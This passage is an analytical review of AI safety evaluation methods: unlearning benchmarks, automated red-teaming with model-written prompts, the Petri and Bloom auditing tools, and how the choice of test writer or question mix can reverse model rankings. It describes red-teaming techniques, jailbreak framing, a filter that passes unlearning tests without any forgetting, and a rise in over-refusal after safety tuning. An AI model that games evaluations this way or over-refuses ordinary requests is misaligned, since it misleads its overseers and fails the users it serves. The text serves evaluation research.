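Of these experiments, only the pipeline ablation by Zhu and colleagues measured removal, and only the steering study measured a safety detector. The studies of shortcuts, subliminal learning and social bias used ordinary training, in which a model learns to reproduce text, labels or preferences. Their results may not apply to a forget set, because unlearning uses the text differently.

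Gradient ascent reverses the training step. If imitating a cat-loving teacher's text moves a student towards the teacher, then unlearning that text should, to a first approximation, move the student away, and it might end up liking cats less. RMU doesn't train the model to predict or avoid particular words, so there's no obvious reason it would make the student like cats more or less. Both predictions are inferences from how the methods work.

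Subliminal learning is strongest when the generator and target model match most closely, as they do when the target generates its own data. The target already has its own traits, though, so any new ones would come only from the prompt, such as a jailbreak that tells it to play a villain.

The retain set is a more likely route. Many methods train the target model on it with ordinary next-word prediction, so if a language model writes the retain texts, the target model learns to imitate them as a student model imitates its teacher. Anthropic's output classifier also has a next-word term in its loss, and part of its training text came from a helpful-only model. To test both routes, a developer could give the generator an unrelated preference, have it write the forget set in one run and the retain set in another, and check after each run whether the target model's preference had changed.

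## Language models as writers of red-team tests

If a red-team model never generates prompts about disability, testing won't reveal that the target model insults disabled people, and the developer will have no reason to train it to stop. Developers also use red-teaming scores to compare models, so a red-team model that writes a narrow range of tests can make the wrong model look safest.

### Half a million questions

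In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for another and used a classifier to pick out the harmful replies. Both models were versions of DeepMind's Gopher, and the second was prompted to act as a chatbot. Given only the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, the first wrote 500,000 questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

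The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the red-team model for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, over 40% of the questions did so, but 78% contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A developer who trained the chatbot on those failures might mostly teach it how to talk about invisibility.

Perez and colleagues warn that a biased red-team model will favour some topics and demographic groups over others. Their main remedy is to generate hundreds of thousands of questions, so that the neglected ones are more likely to appear. They also advise writing prompts for specific subjects. Finally, they recommend examining small groups of failures, because a failure that is rare in the test may be common in use.

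### What more sampling can't reach

Suppose a red-team model writes a certain type of question with probability $p$. The chance of getting at least one in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

In 500,000 attempts, a type of question with a one-in-100,000 chance of being generated on each attempt is almost certain to appear. If the chance per attempt is one in ten million, the type has only about a 5% chance of appearing at all, and raising that to 95% would take about 30 million attempts. If the target model fails on 2% of these questions, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 1.5 billion attempts.

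Some questions have no chance of appearing. Perez and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which picks each token from only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a question needs a token outside that group at any point, the red-team model can't generate it from the same prompt, no matter how many samples the developer draws. Safety training may also push the probability of some hostile questions close to zero. Changing the prompt can help with both problems, but the developer has to know what to ask for.

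### How two writers can reverse a ranking

The attack success rate is the share of test questions that make the target model fail. It depends on both the target model and the mix of questions:

$$R = \sum_k q_k f_k$$

Here the red-team model determines $q_k$, the share of questions of type $k$, and $f_k$ is how often the target model fails on that type.

In a hypothetical example, model A gives offensive replies to 2% of questions containing crude insults and 20% of questions based on a stereotype about jobs. For model B, the rates are 10% and 8%. Two red-team models, X and Y, write only these two types of question, in different proportions.

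| Red-team model | Questions with insults | Questions with stereotypes | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Y | 20% | 80% | 16.4% | 8.4% |

Model A looks safer on questions written by red-team model X, while model B looks safer on those written by Y. A million more questions from each would make both results more precise but wouldn't resolve the conflict. Model A looks safer whenever insults make up more than 60% of the questions, so the developer needs to know what real users ask, and neither red-team model can provide that information.

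### Seven writers and four chatbots

Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, found a similar reversal with real models. They were concerned that policy documents in the United States and Europe call for red-teaming without explaining how to do it, so a developer could choose, deliberately or not, a test that makes a discriminatory model look fair.

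Seven language models wrote the red-team questions: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, the base Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 13B and Flan-T5 XXL. Each was given ten example questions, most of them hostile, and wrote 1,000 more with a placeholder for the name of a group. Four chatbots then answered every question with "women" in the placeholder: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. The Detoxify classifier scored each sentence of the replies for toxicity, and an attack counted as successful if any sentence scored 0.2 or more.

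Zollo and colleagues concluded from the results of all seven red-team models that Llama 3 8B had the weakest protection against offensive speech about women. But when Mistral 7B wrote the questions, Llama 3 8B appeared the least discriminatory of the four models tested. A developer who had reasonably chosen to use only Mistral 7B could have picked Llama 3 8B as the fairest model.

The four chatbots and the scoring stayed the same, so the reversal must come from the questions or from chance. The choice of red-team model may not fully explain the reversal, though, because the researchers tuned each model's sampling settings by hand. The temperature, which controls how random the text is, ranged from 0.4 to 1.2. Among the chatbots, Llama 3 8B answered at a temperature of 1.2 and the others at 0.7 to 0.9. This difference may have contributed to Llama's poor overall result, but it can't explain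 why Llama did well on Mistral's questions.

Chance could also explain small gaps between chatbots. With 1,000 questions and a success rate of 10%, the standard error is about one percentage point. Zollo and colleagues don't test whether the gaps on Mistral's questions are larger than chance would produce. Their colour coding also standardises the rates, so a small gap can look as striking as a large one.

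They also don't examine how Mistral's questions differed from the rest. Mistral may have covered different subjects or used a milder tone. The wording could also have affected the scores directly, since a chatbot's reply that repeats a hostile question to reject it might cross the low threshold for toxicity.

Their short-term remedy is to use several red-team models or techniques together. This would have exposed Llama 3 8B's weakness, and it makes it harder for a developer to pick a flattering test. But someone still has to decide how to weight each set of questions, and all the sets can miss the same problems.

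Like the choice of red-team model, the placement of a question in a conversation can change how models rank. In another experiment, Zollo and colleagues asked hostile questions about gay people either on their own or after one to five exchanges about mathematics or health. Gemma 2 2B looked more discriminatory than Gemma 2 9B when the questions came alone, but less discriminatory when they came later in a conversation.

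### Choosing the topics before writing the questions

A developer can avoid leaving the choice of subjects to chance by listing them first. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) do this in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* with a system called HARM, which divides eight broad kinds of risk into 71 axes, 274 smaller groups and 2,255 specific descriptors. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote about 128,000 questions, an average of about 57 per descriptor, with the software steering it towards descriptors that had received few so far.

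However, a language model also helped write the list. For bias, Zhang and colleagues used an existing taxonomy of nearly 600 terms, and for the other seven kinds of risk they had GPT-4 draft similar taxonomies. They used human red-teamers' questions as examples where these matched a descriptor, and had GPT-4 write the rest. The examples therefore relied most on GPT-4 for the subjects that people had overlooked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not cover every malicious intention.

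Their scores for separate risks show how easily the mix of questions can decide a ranking. On a scale where 100 is safest, Vicuna 7B scored 82.4 on crime and 74.6 on misinformation, while Zephyr 7B scored 65.7 and 84.3. Vicuna was slightly ahead overall, at 77.7 against 75.5. In a test with 80% misinformation and 20% crime, Zephyr would have led 80.6 to 76.2. Publishing the scores for each risk at least lets readers apply their own weights.

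Zhang and colleagues also used the failures they found to repair Zephyr. They paired 3,808 questions it had answered badly with better answers and added them to its training data. Its safety scores rose, including on two outside datasets, so the improvement wasn't limited to the questions in the test. But it also refused 16.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2.8%.

Lists can guide human testers as well. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 people instructions that software assembled from up to five parts, such as the rule the target model should break and the demographic group to ask about. They compared the resulting conversations with two earlier human red-teaming datasets, from Anthropic and the DEF CON hacker conference, and with conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. The table shows the share of each dataset in five of the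 20 themes they identified.

| Theme | Flagged by users | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gender and racial bias, women | 2.1% | 25.5% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 1.0% | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

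STAR's instructions got its testers to concentrate on the subjects they were given. Testers in the other two projects had more freedom but also clustered, often on subjects the organisers hadn't singled out. The table's two largest themes among real users' complaints hardly appear in any of the tests. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because STAR's testers couldn't upload files and users probably also flag answers that are merely unhelpful. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing datasets and didn't run a controlled experiment. Still, the comparison shows that using people instead of a language model doesn't guarantee coverage.

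### Harms that nobody listed

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automated red-teaming beats people only at searching for harms that somebody has already listed. Better search won't reveal a harm missing from the list, because noticing one usually takes familiarity with the place where it occurs. Gaikwad compares this to cryptography in the early 1990s, when academics focused on the mathematics while fraud against cash machines mostly exploited faulty installations and human procedures.

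In a small test, Gaikwad gave 75 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, to Llama 3.1 8B in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages combined. The reported p-value of 0.0013 is probably too small, because the calculation treats the five translations of each request as independent. A program translated the requests and a small classifier judged the answers, so errors in either step could have affected the count.

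The result is good evidence that testing only in English misses failures, but it doesn't quite support the larger argument. The harms were already on HarmBench's list, and software found the failures once a person had decided to try other languages. Comparing local evaluators with an automated attacker given only an English-centred list would be much more informative. Gaikwad says the argument would fail if the attacker found harms specific to non-Western countries as often as the evaluators did.

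Gaikwad also cites STAR as evidence that testers find the failures their background prepares them to expect, but STAR's results support this less than the citation suggests. Half of its attacks on demographic groups came from members of the targeted group, and these succeeded about as often as the rest. Group members did judge the replies differently, but that difference concerns grading tests rather than writing them.

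One useful proposal is to measure separately how well a method searches a given list of harms and how quickly it adds new kinds of harm to that list. HARM's even spread of questions helps with the search. Real users' complaints, like those in the STAR comparison, could help extend the list, though only with harms to people who know how to complain and get heard.

### Tests written from a description

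Current tools can build a simulated situation from a short written description. With Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a "seed instruction" describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the target model, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. Petri is now in its third version, and Anthropic has handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* lets users choose the auditor.

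People write Petri's seeds and so choose the broad subjects, while the auditor fills in the details. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that vague seeds led auditors to invent implausible details. The developers reduced this problem by adding more background. When they also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, several target models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some of them missed the opportunities. Rewriting a scenario can therefore lower a model's score without changing the model's inclinations.

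The 2026 version ran 181 seeds with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Using two reduces the influence of either one, but the published scores are averages, so readers can't tell from them whether the two would have ranked the target models differently. Anthropic also cautions that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary".

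Bloom, which is now part of Petri, leaves more to the language model. The researcher describes one behaviour, and a model writes the scenarios that test for it. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 each write 100 scenarios for measuring political bias, and repeated the experiment three times.

All four models covered political topics fairly evenly, but Claude and Grok mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi mostly asked about policy. Grok wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant, Kimi wrote significantly more with a conservative slant, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. A target model that shows bias only when a user takes a side would probably look fairer with GPT-5's questions than with Grok's. Gupta and colleagues analysed only the questions and didn't report how changing the model that wrote them affected any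 target model's score.

None of the four models wrote many questions about culture, so combining them wouldn't have filled that gap. The questions also depended heavily on the instructions. Adding two slanted examples produced more slanted questions on both sides. When Claude was allowed to search the web, with the two main US parties' websites suggested as inspiration, its questions became mostly neutral and about policy.

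The experiments on ranking used a different behaviour, a model's tendency to favour its own work when judging. Gupta and colleagues compared four Claude models and measured how consistent the ranking was with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluator model reasoned. For $m$ settings, W converts to the average correlation between any two rankings:

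$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

With four levels of reasoning, a W of 0.38 means an average correlation of only about 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every setting, but the order of the other three models changed considerably. These experiments didn't vary the model that wrote the scenarios. Bloom's published comparisons of 16 models also used Opus 4.1 at every stage, so they can't show whether a different writer would produce the same rankings.

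Gupta and colleagues varied the model that acts out the scenarios, using target models with known unusual behaviour. One target was instructed to become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios in advance, and four models each played them out with this target and with an ordinary one. On a ten-point scale, the enthusiastic model scored about six points higher than the ordinary one in most versions of the test, but only one point higher when GPT-5 ran the conversations. A developer relying on GPT-5 alone might have missed the trait.

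## Checking the result with model-written tests and model judges

After unlearning, a developer has to test whether the concept is gone, and the cheapest way is to have a language model write the questions. But if the same model also wrote the forget set, it may leave the same part of the concept out of both. The target model then keeps that knowledge, and the test doesn't reveal it.

### How a gap survives its own test

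Suppose a concept consists of 100 facts, all of which the target model knows. The generator describes 70 of them, and unlearning removes exactly those 70. If $F$ is the set of facts in the forget set and $T$ is the set of facts in the test, the share that appears to be gone is

$$\frac{|F \cap T|}{|T|}$$

The true share is 70%. The table shows the result of four possible tests.

| Writer of the test | Facts tested | Tested facts still known | Apparent removal |
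|---|---|---|---|
| The same generator | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| A similar model | 80 | 12 | 85% |
| An unrelated model | 80 | 24 | 70% |
| An expert with the full list | 100 | 30 | 70% |

The generator omits 30 facts. The similar model omits 20, and 18 of them are among the generator's 30. The unrelated model also omits 20, but only six of them are among the generator's 30, which is the number expected by chance.

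Writing more questions doesn't help if they all come from the generator. A thousand questions about the 70 facts would miss all the facts that remain, whereas ten facts picked at random from the full list would include at least one of them 98% of the time. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the target model would score 25% on the generator's test, which looks like complete removal because it matches guessing, but 47.5% on a test covering the full list.

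Real forgetting spreads somewhat to facts outside the forget set, which would narrow the difference. The same flaw can also hide over-erasure. If a generator doesn't treat biosafety as knowledge to keep, it won't write questions to check whether that knowledge survived.

Holding back some of the generator's examples for testing only partly solves the problem. The CRCE experiments on image models used held-out synonyms from o1. Such a test shows whether erasure spreads to those synonyms, but not whether it spreads to phrases o1 didn't generate.

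Model-written tests are already common. *Leak@k* (2025) notes that GPT-4 wrote the 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in TOFU and 100 questions about BBC articles for the MUSE-News benchmark. Neither test is circular in itself, because TOFU's pairs are the knowledge to be removed and the news questions are based on actual articles. The risk of circularity is greatest when a model writes both the examples and the test from only a concept's name.

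### Judging the forget set before training

A developer can also check the forget set directly by asking a model judge whether its texts are relevant. Zhu and colleagues had two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2-VL 72B, compare pairs of texts, with each text cut to 200 words. The two judges disagreed about whether the textbook set was the most relevant for cybersecurity, so a developer's choice of forget set could have depended on which one they used.

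Even when the judges agreed, their preference was a poor predictor of which text would work better for removal. For biosecurity, both preferred GPT-4o-mini's textbook to WMDP's expert-collected papers, but the papers worked better on average. The judges may have preferred the textbook because its passages usually state their subject, while the opening of a paper on viral genetics may never mention biosecurity.

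Comparing texts in pairs also can't show what the whole set is missing. For example, a forget set with 20,000 copies of one excellent passage would win most of its comparisons.

Xu and colleagues object that model judges can be biased, so they measure the embedding distance between texts and the domain's name instead. They sample 1,000 texts but count only the $K$ nearest. If $K$ were 100, a set with 900 off-topic texts could score as well as one that was entirely on topic. They measure the distance on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, a method that is designed to keep similar points together but often distorts longer distances.

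The larger problem is that the measure gives better scores to text that is closer to the keyword naming the concept, which probably explains the Harry Potter novels' poor score. A sentence about "the importance of biosecurity" is probably closer to the keyword than instructions for altering a virus, although the developer most wants to remove the instructions.

Comparing what different forget sets remove is more informative. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* does this with the sets of WMDP questions that two unlearned models answer incorrectly, $\mathcal{E}_1$ and $\mathcal{E}_2$:

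$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\mathcal{E}_1 \cap \mathcal{E}_2|}{|\mathcal{E}_1 \cup \mathcal{E}_2|}$$

The paper compares damaged or reworded versions of one forget set, but a developer could use the same measure to compare forget sets from two generators. The result needs a baseline, because two models that guess independently on every question would each get 75% wrong and have an overlap of $0.5625/0.9375 = 0.6$. The measure also can't detect knowledge that WMDP's questions don't cover.

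### Indirect prompts for image models

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) point out in *EMMA* that researchers often test concept erasure on a few concepts with simple, direct prompts. The EraseEval protocol, which Fuchi and Takagi introduced in *Erasing with Precision*, also uses indirect prompts and relies heavily on GPT-4o.

In the first part, GPT-4o writes a prompt that names the concept. The original and the erased model each draw it, GPT-4o captions both pictures, and the score $M_1$ measures how similar the captions are. After the erasure of Elon Musk, for example, "a photo of Elon Musk" should still produce a photo of a person. In the second part, GPT-4o writes a prompt that suggests the concept without naming it, and $M_2$ compares the two pictures directly. Any picture in which the concept still appears scores zero in both parts. Finally, $M_3$ and $M_4$ measure how well the model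 still handles ordinary captions. The overall score is

$$M = \sqrt[4]{M_1 M_2 M_3 M_4}$$

The procedure keeps an indirect prompt only if the original model draws the concept when given it. Otherwise, GPT-4o tries again, up to five times. This check is a strength because it would have rejected many of o1's phrases for Tom Cruise, which rarely made Stable Diffusion draw him.

GPT-4o didn't supply the prompts for seven of the 18 concepts. Fuchi and Takagi wrote the prompts for Pikachu, Homer Simpson, the artist Greg Rutkowski and the tench (a fish) by hand, and took those for Donald Trump, Emma Watson and Angela Merkel from an existing dataset. These seven include all four living people among the 18. Fuchi and Takagi warn that moderation or safety training can stop a model from giving the expected response, so a fully automatic version might have had no test for the people most likely to request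 erasure.

Training on GPT-4o's captions didn't give concept ablation an advantage. The method had the lowest $M_2$ of all 11 methods for objects and for copyrighted characters and logos, probably because every caption had to name the concept. Using one model to write both the training examples and the test questions is therefore only a problem if both leave out the same things.

EraseEval would miss any association that GPT-4o doesn't produce, such as the link between "rhodesian" and nudity in Stable Diffusion. Receler's results showed that it would also miss most damage to close neighbours.

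The overall score can also hide failures. Fuchi and Takagi average each measure over all the concepts in a category before combining the measures. ESD scored 0.617 for objects, even though the model still drew cats, dogs and frogs every time it was asked to. If they had combined the measures for each object first, ESD would have scored zero on three of the six objects.

The judges also make errors. A picture counts as a failure only if a GPT model and a separate detector both find the concept, so erasure can look successful if either one misses it. Fuchi and Takagi chose GPT-4o as the captioner after comparing four models on a picture of wooden moai, the statues of Easter Island. They write that only GPT-4o recognised the picture correctly, but its caption describes the statues as "made of stone".

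A quick check by people can catch some bad prompts. Wei and colleagues asked four native English speakers to match each of 94 indirect prompts to one of five concepts. The speakers chose correctly 91% of the time for short prompts and 93% for long ones. This shows that the prompts make sense to people, but it can't identify which prompts are missing.

### A tool that plans its own test

In a paper in *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026), the proceedings of a CVPR workshop, Scott Mahan and colleagues describe an automated tool called autoeval-unlearning. A user enters a concept, and a language model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, lists broader categories, similar concepts ("siblings"), attributes, specific instances and things that often appear alongside it. The model then answers yes-or-no questions to determine which attributes belong only to the target concept. If the target is Star Wars, unlearning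 should remove lightsabers and Darth Vader but keep spaceships and Star Trek.

Model-written tests cover more kinds of error than a list of synonyms does, and they check for over-erasure as well as under-erasure. But some of the test plans have obvious gaps. The plan for Mickey Mouse lists no unique attributes or specific instances, so the test for leftovers has nothing to check. It lists his ears and gloves as attributes he shares with others, and *Steamboat Willie*, his most famous early film, only as something that appears alongside him. The plan for Star Wars lists the Stargate series twice among its ten siblings.

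The tool writes harder prompts using the two unique attributes that most often bring the concept back. This is a sensible way to find a weakness, but it narrows the test. All 12 sample captions for Harry Potter mention both Ron Weasley and Gryffindor. Eight also contain the words "Harry Potter", so those eight are not indirect prompts.

The developers also used the tool to improve erasure by adding siblings to the retain set and unique attributes to the forget set. They generated separate lists for training and testing, which prevents direct copying, but a second run of the same prompts could still leave out the same things. The developers acknowledge that the tool can't cover every related concept and may struggle with specialised fields such as medicine. They suggest switching to a stronger or more specialised model, which would help if the first model lacked knowledge, but not if both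 models avoided the subject.

### Small changes that reverse a result

Tests can mislead even when they cover the right facts. For their position paper *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers and found that 82% tested models with separate sets of questions about forgotten and retained material. They then changed the questions in ways that should have made no difference.

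The TOFU prompts combined questions about two fictitious authors, one the model should have forgotten and one it should remember. A model trained to decline questions about the first author often refused to answer either question. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten material, often did the same, though in one example it answered both questions correctly and so revealed the forgotten author. Gradient ascent was much more stable, but it had done worse to begin with.

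A test with WMDP replaced one wrong option in harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. The right answer was still there, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. After RMU, accuracy fell by 28 points overall, to nearly the level of guessing. This fits the earlier finding that RMU disrupted a model whenever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter. A language model that writes the retention questions may use none of the forgotten topic's vocabulary, and so never trigger this failure.

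Thaker and colleagues also showed that a model can pass a test without forgetting anything. Every question-answer pair in TOFU contains an author's name, so they blocked any exchange that mentioned one of the names to be forgotten. This filter handled 100% of the retained questions correctly and at least 99.7% of the others. The one question it missed used only a surname. A language model asked to write questions about a concept will probably name the concept in most of them, so its test would have the same weakness.

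On WMDP, ECO's classifier had learned to rely on the topic line that the testing software puts before each question. Many of the harmless topics contained the word "college". Without the topic line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The format of a question can matter just as much. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept both text and pictures, using examples they had kept out of the unlearning data. After RMU, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 4.5% on classification questions with pictures, but only from 79.9% to 74.1% on text-only questions. Someone who tested only with pictures would conclude that the knowledge was gone. Of eight earlier benchmarks they reviewed, five tested models on the same data used for unlearning, and the other three only partly separated the test data from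 the unlearning data.

Changing the test can also make unlearning look worse than it is. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that some tests give the model the missing information, for example by training it further before questioning it. Giving the same test to a model that never learned the material would show how many of the right answers come from the test.

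Thaker and colleagues recommend adding question formats and holding some back until the end. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues from the same research group, combines forgotten and retained material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its Harry Potter questions, so the improved test still depends on which questions one model generates.

### Checks that don't depend on the generator

Questions written by experts are the best protection for dangerous subjects, because experts decide what matters without seeing the generator's list. They are expensive, but even 100 would be useful. At WMDP's price of roughly 50 dollars each, they would cost about 5,000 dollars and give a standard error of four to five percentage points, small enough to distinguish a score of 28% from one of 49%. The experts may share blind spots, though, and multiple-choice questions don't measure what a model would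 write unprompted. Developers who use the questions to tune their method also need new ones for the final test.

Human-written test text is easier to get when the unwanted material is a known work. The CleanSlate benchmark by Jha and Allouah tests models on actual songs and books, so it can easily check both the works requested for removal and others like them. When they used UNDIAL to unlearn the exact passages in the test, it removed all of the requested ones on three models, and average general ability rose by 0.1 points. It also removed 84.1% of the passages from other works, which the usual measures would not have shown. The passage test detects only near-exact recitation, so the benchmark adds 12,088 factual questions. A Gemini model wrote these from the text of the works, so it didn't have to rely on memory. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, in *From Chaos to Clarity*, also generate questions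 from source documents, using a graph of the facts they contain. A model working from a source is less likely to forget material, but a cautious one could still skip the dangerous parts.

When a subject has no definitive text, researchers can plant a known list of facts in a model and then try to remove them, as Kim and colleagues did with TOFU. Thaker and colleagues favour such tests because developers can also train a comparison model without the facts. But Chew and colleagues found that planted knowledge disappeared much faster than knowledge from the original training. Planted facts are therefore good for finding gaps in a forget set, but they are a poor guide to how completely a method will remove real knowledge.

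Real users' questions can include wording and interests that are missing from questions written by experts or models. They usually become available only after release, and someone has to read private conversations to label them. Examples of rare subjects are also hard to find. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns the concept, collecting 100 examples means searching about ten million conversations. Even then, ordinary users may not ask what a determined attacker would.

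The cheapest outside check is a test written by a model from a different family. Fuchi and Takagi's whole evaluation cost about 30 dollars, so almost anyone could afford to have a second or third model write tests. Like combining generators, this should catch accidental omissions but not those that the models share because of similar safety training. Two model judges may also disagree, with no way to tell which is right.

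None of these studies measured how much more a model seems to forget when the generator of its forget set also writes the test. Zhu and colleagues' experiment would be a good place to start, because three generators had already written biosecurity texts for the same target models. Each generator could also write a test, and researchers could run every unlearned model on all three tests and WMDP's questions. If models consistently seemed to forget more on the test written by the generator of their forget set, the difference would directly measure this effect.
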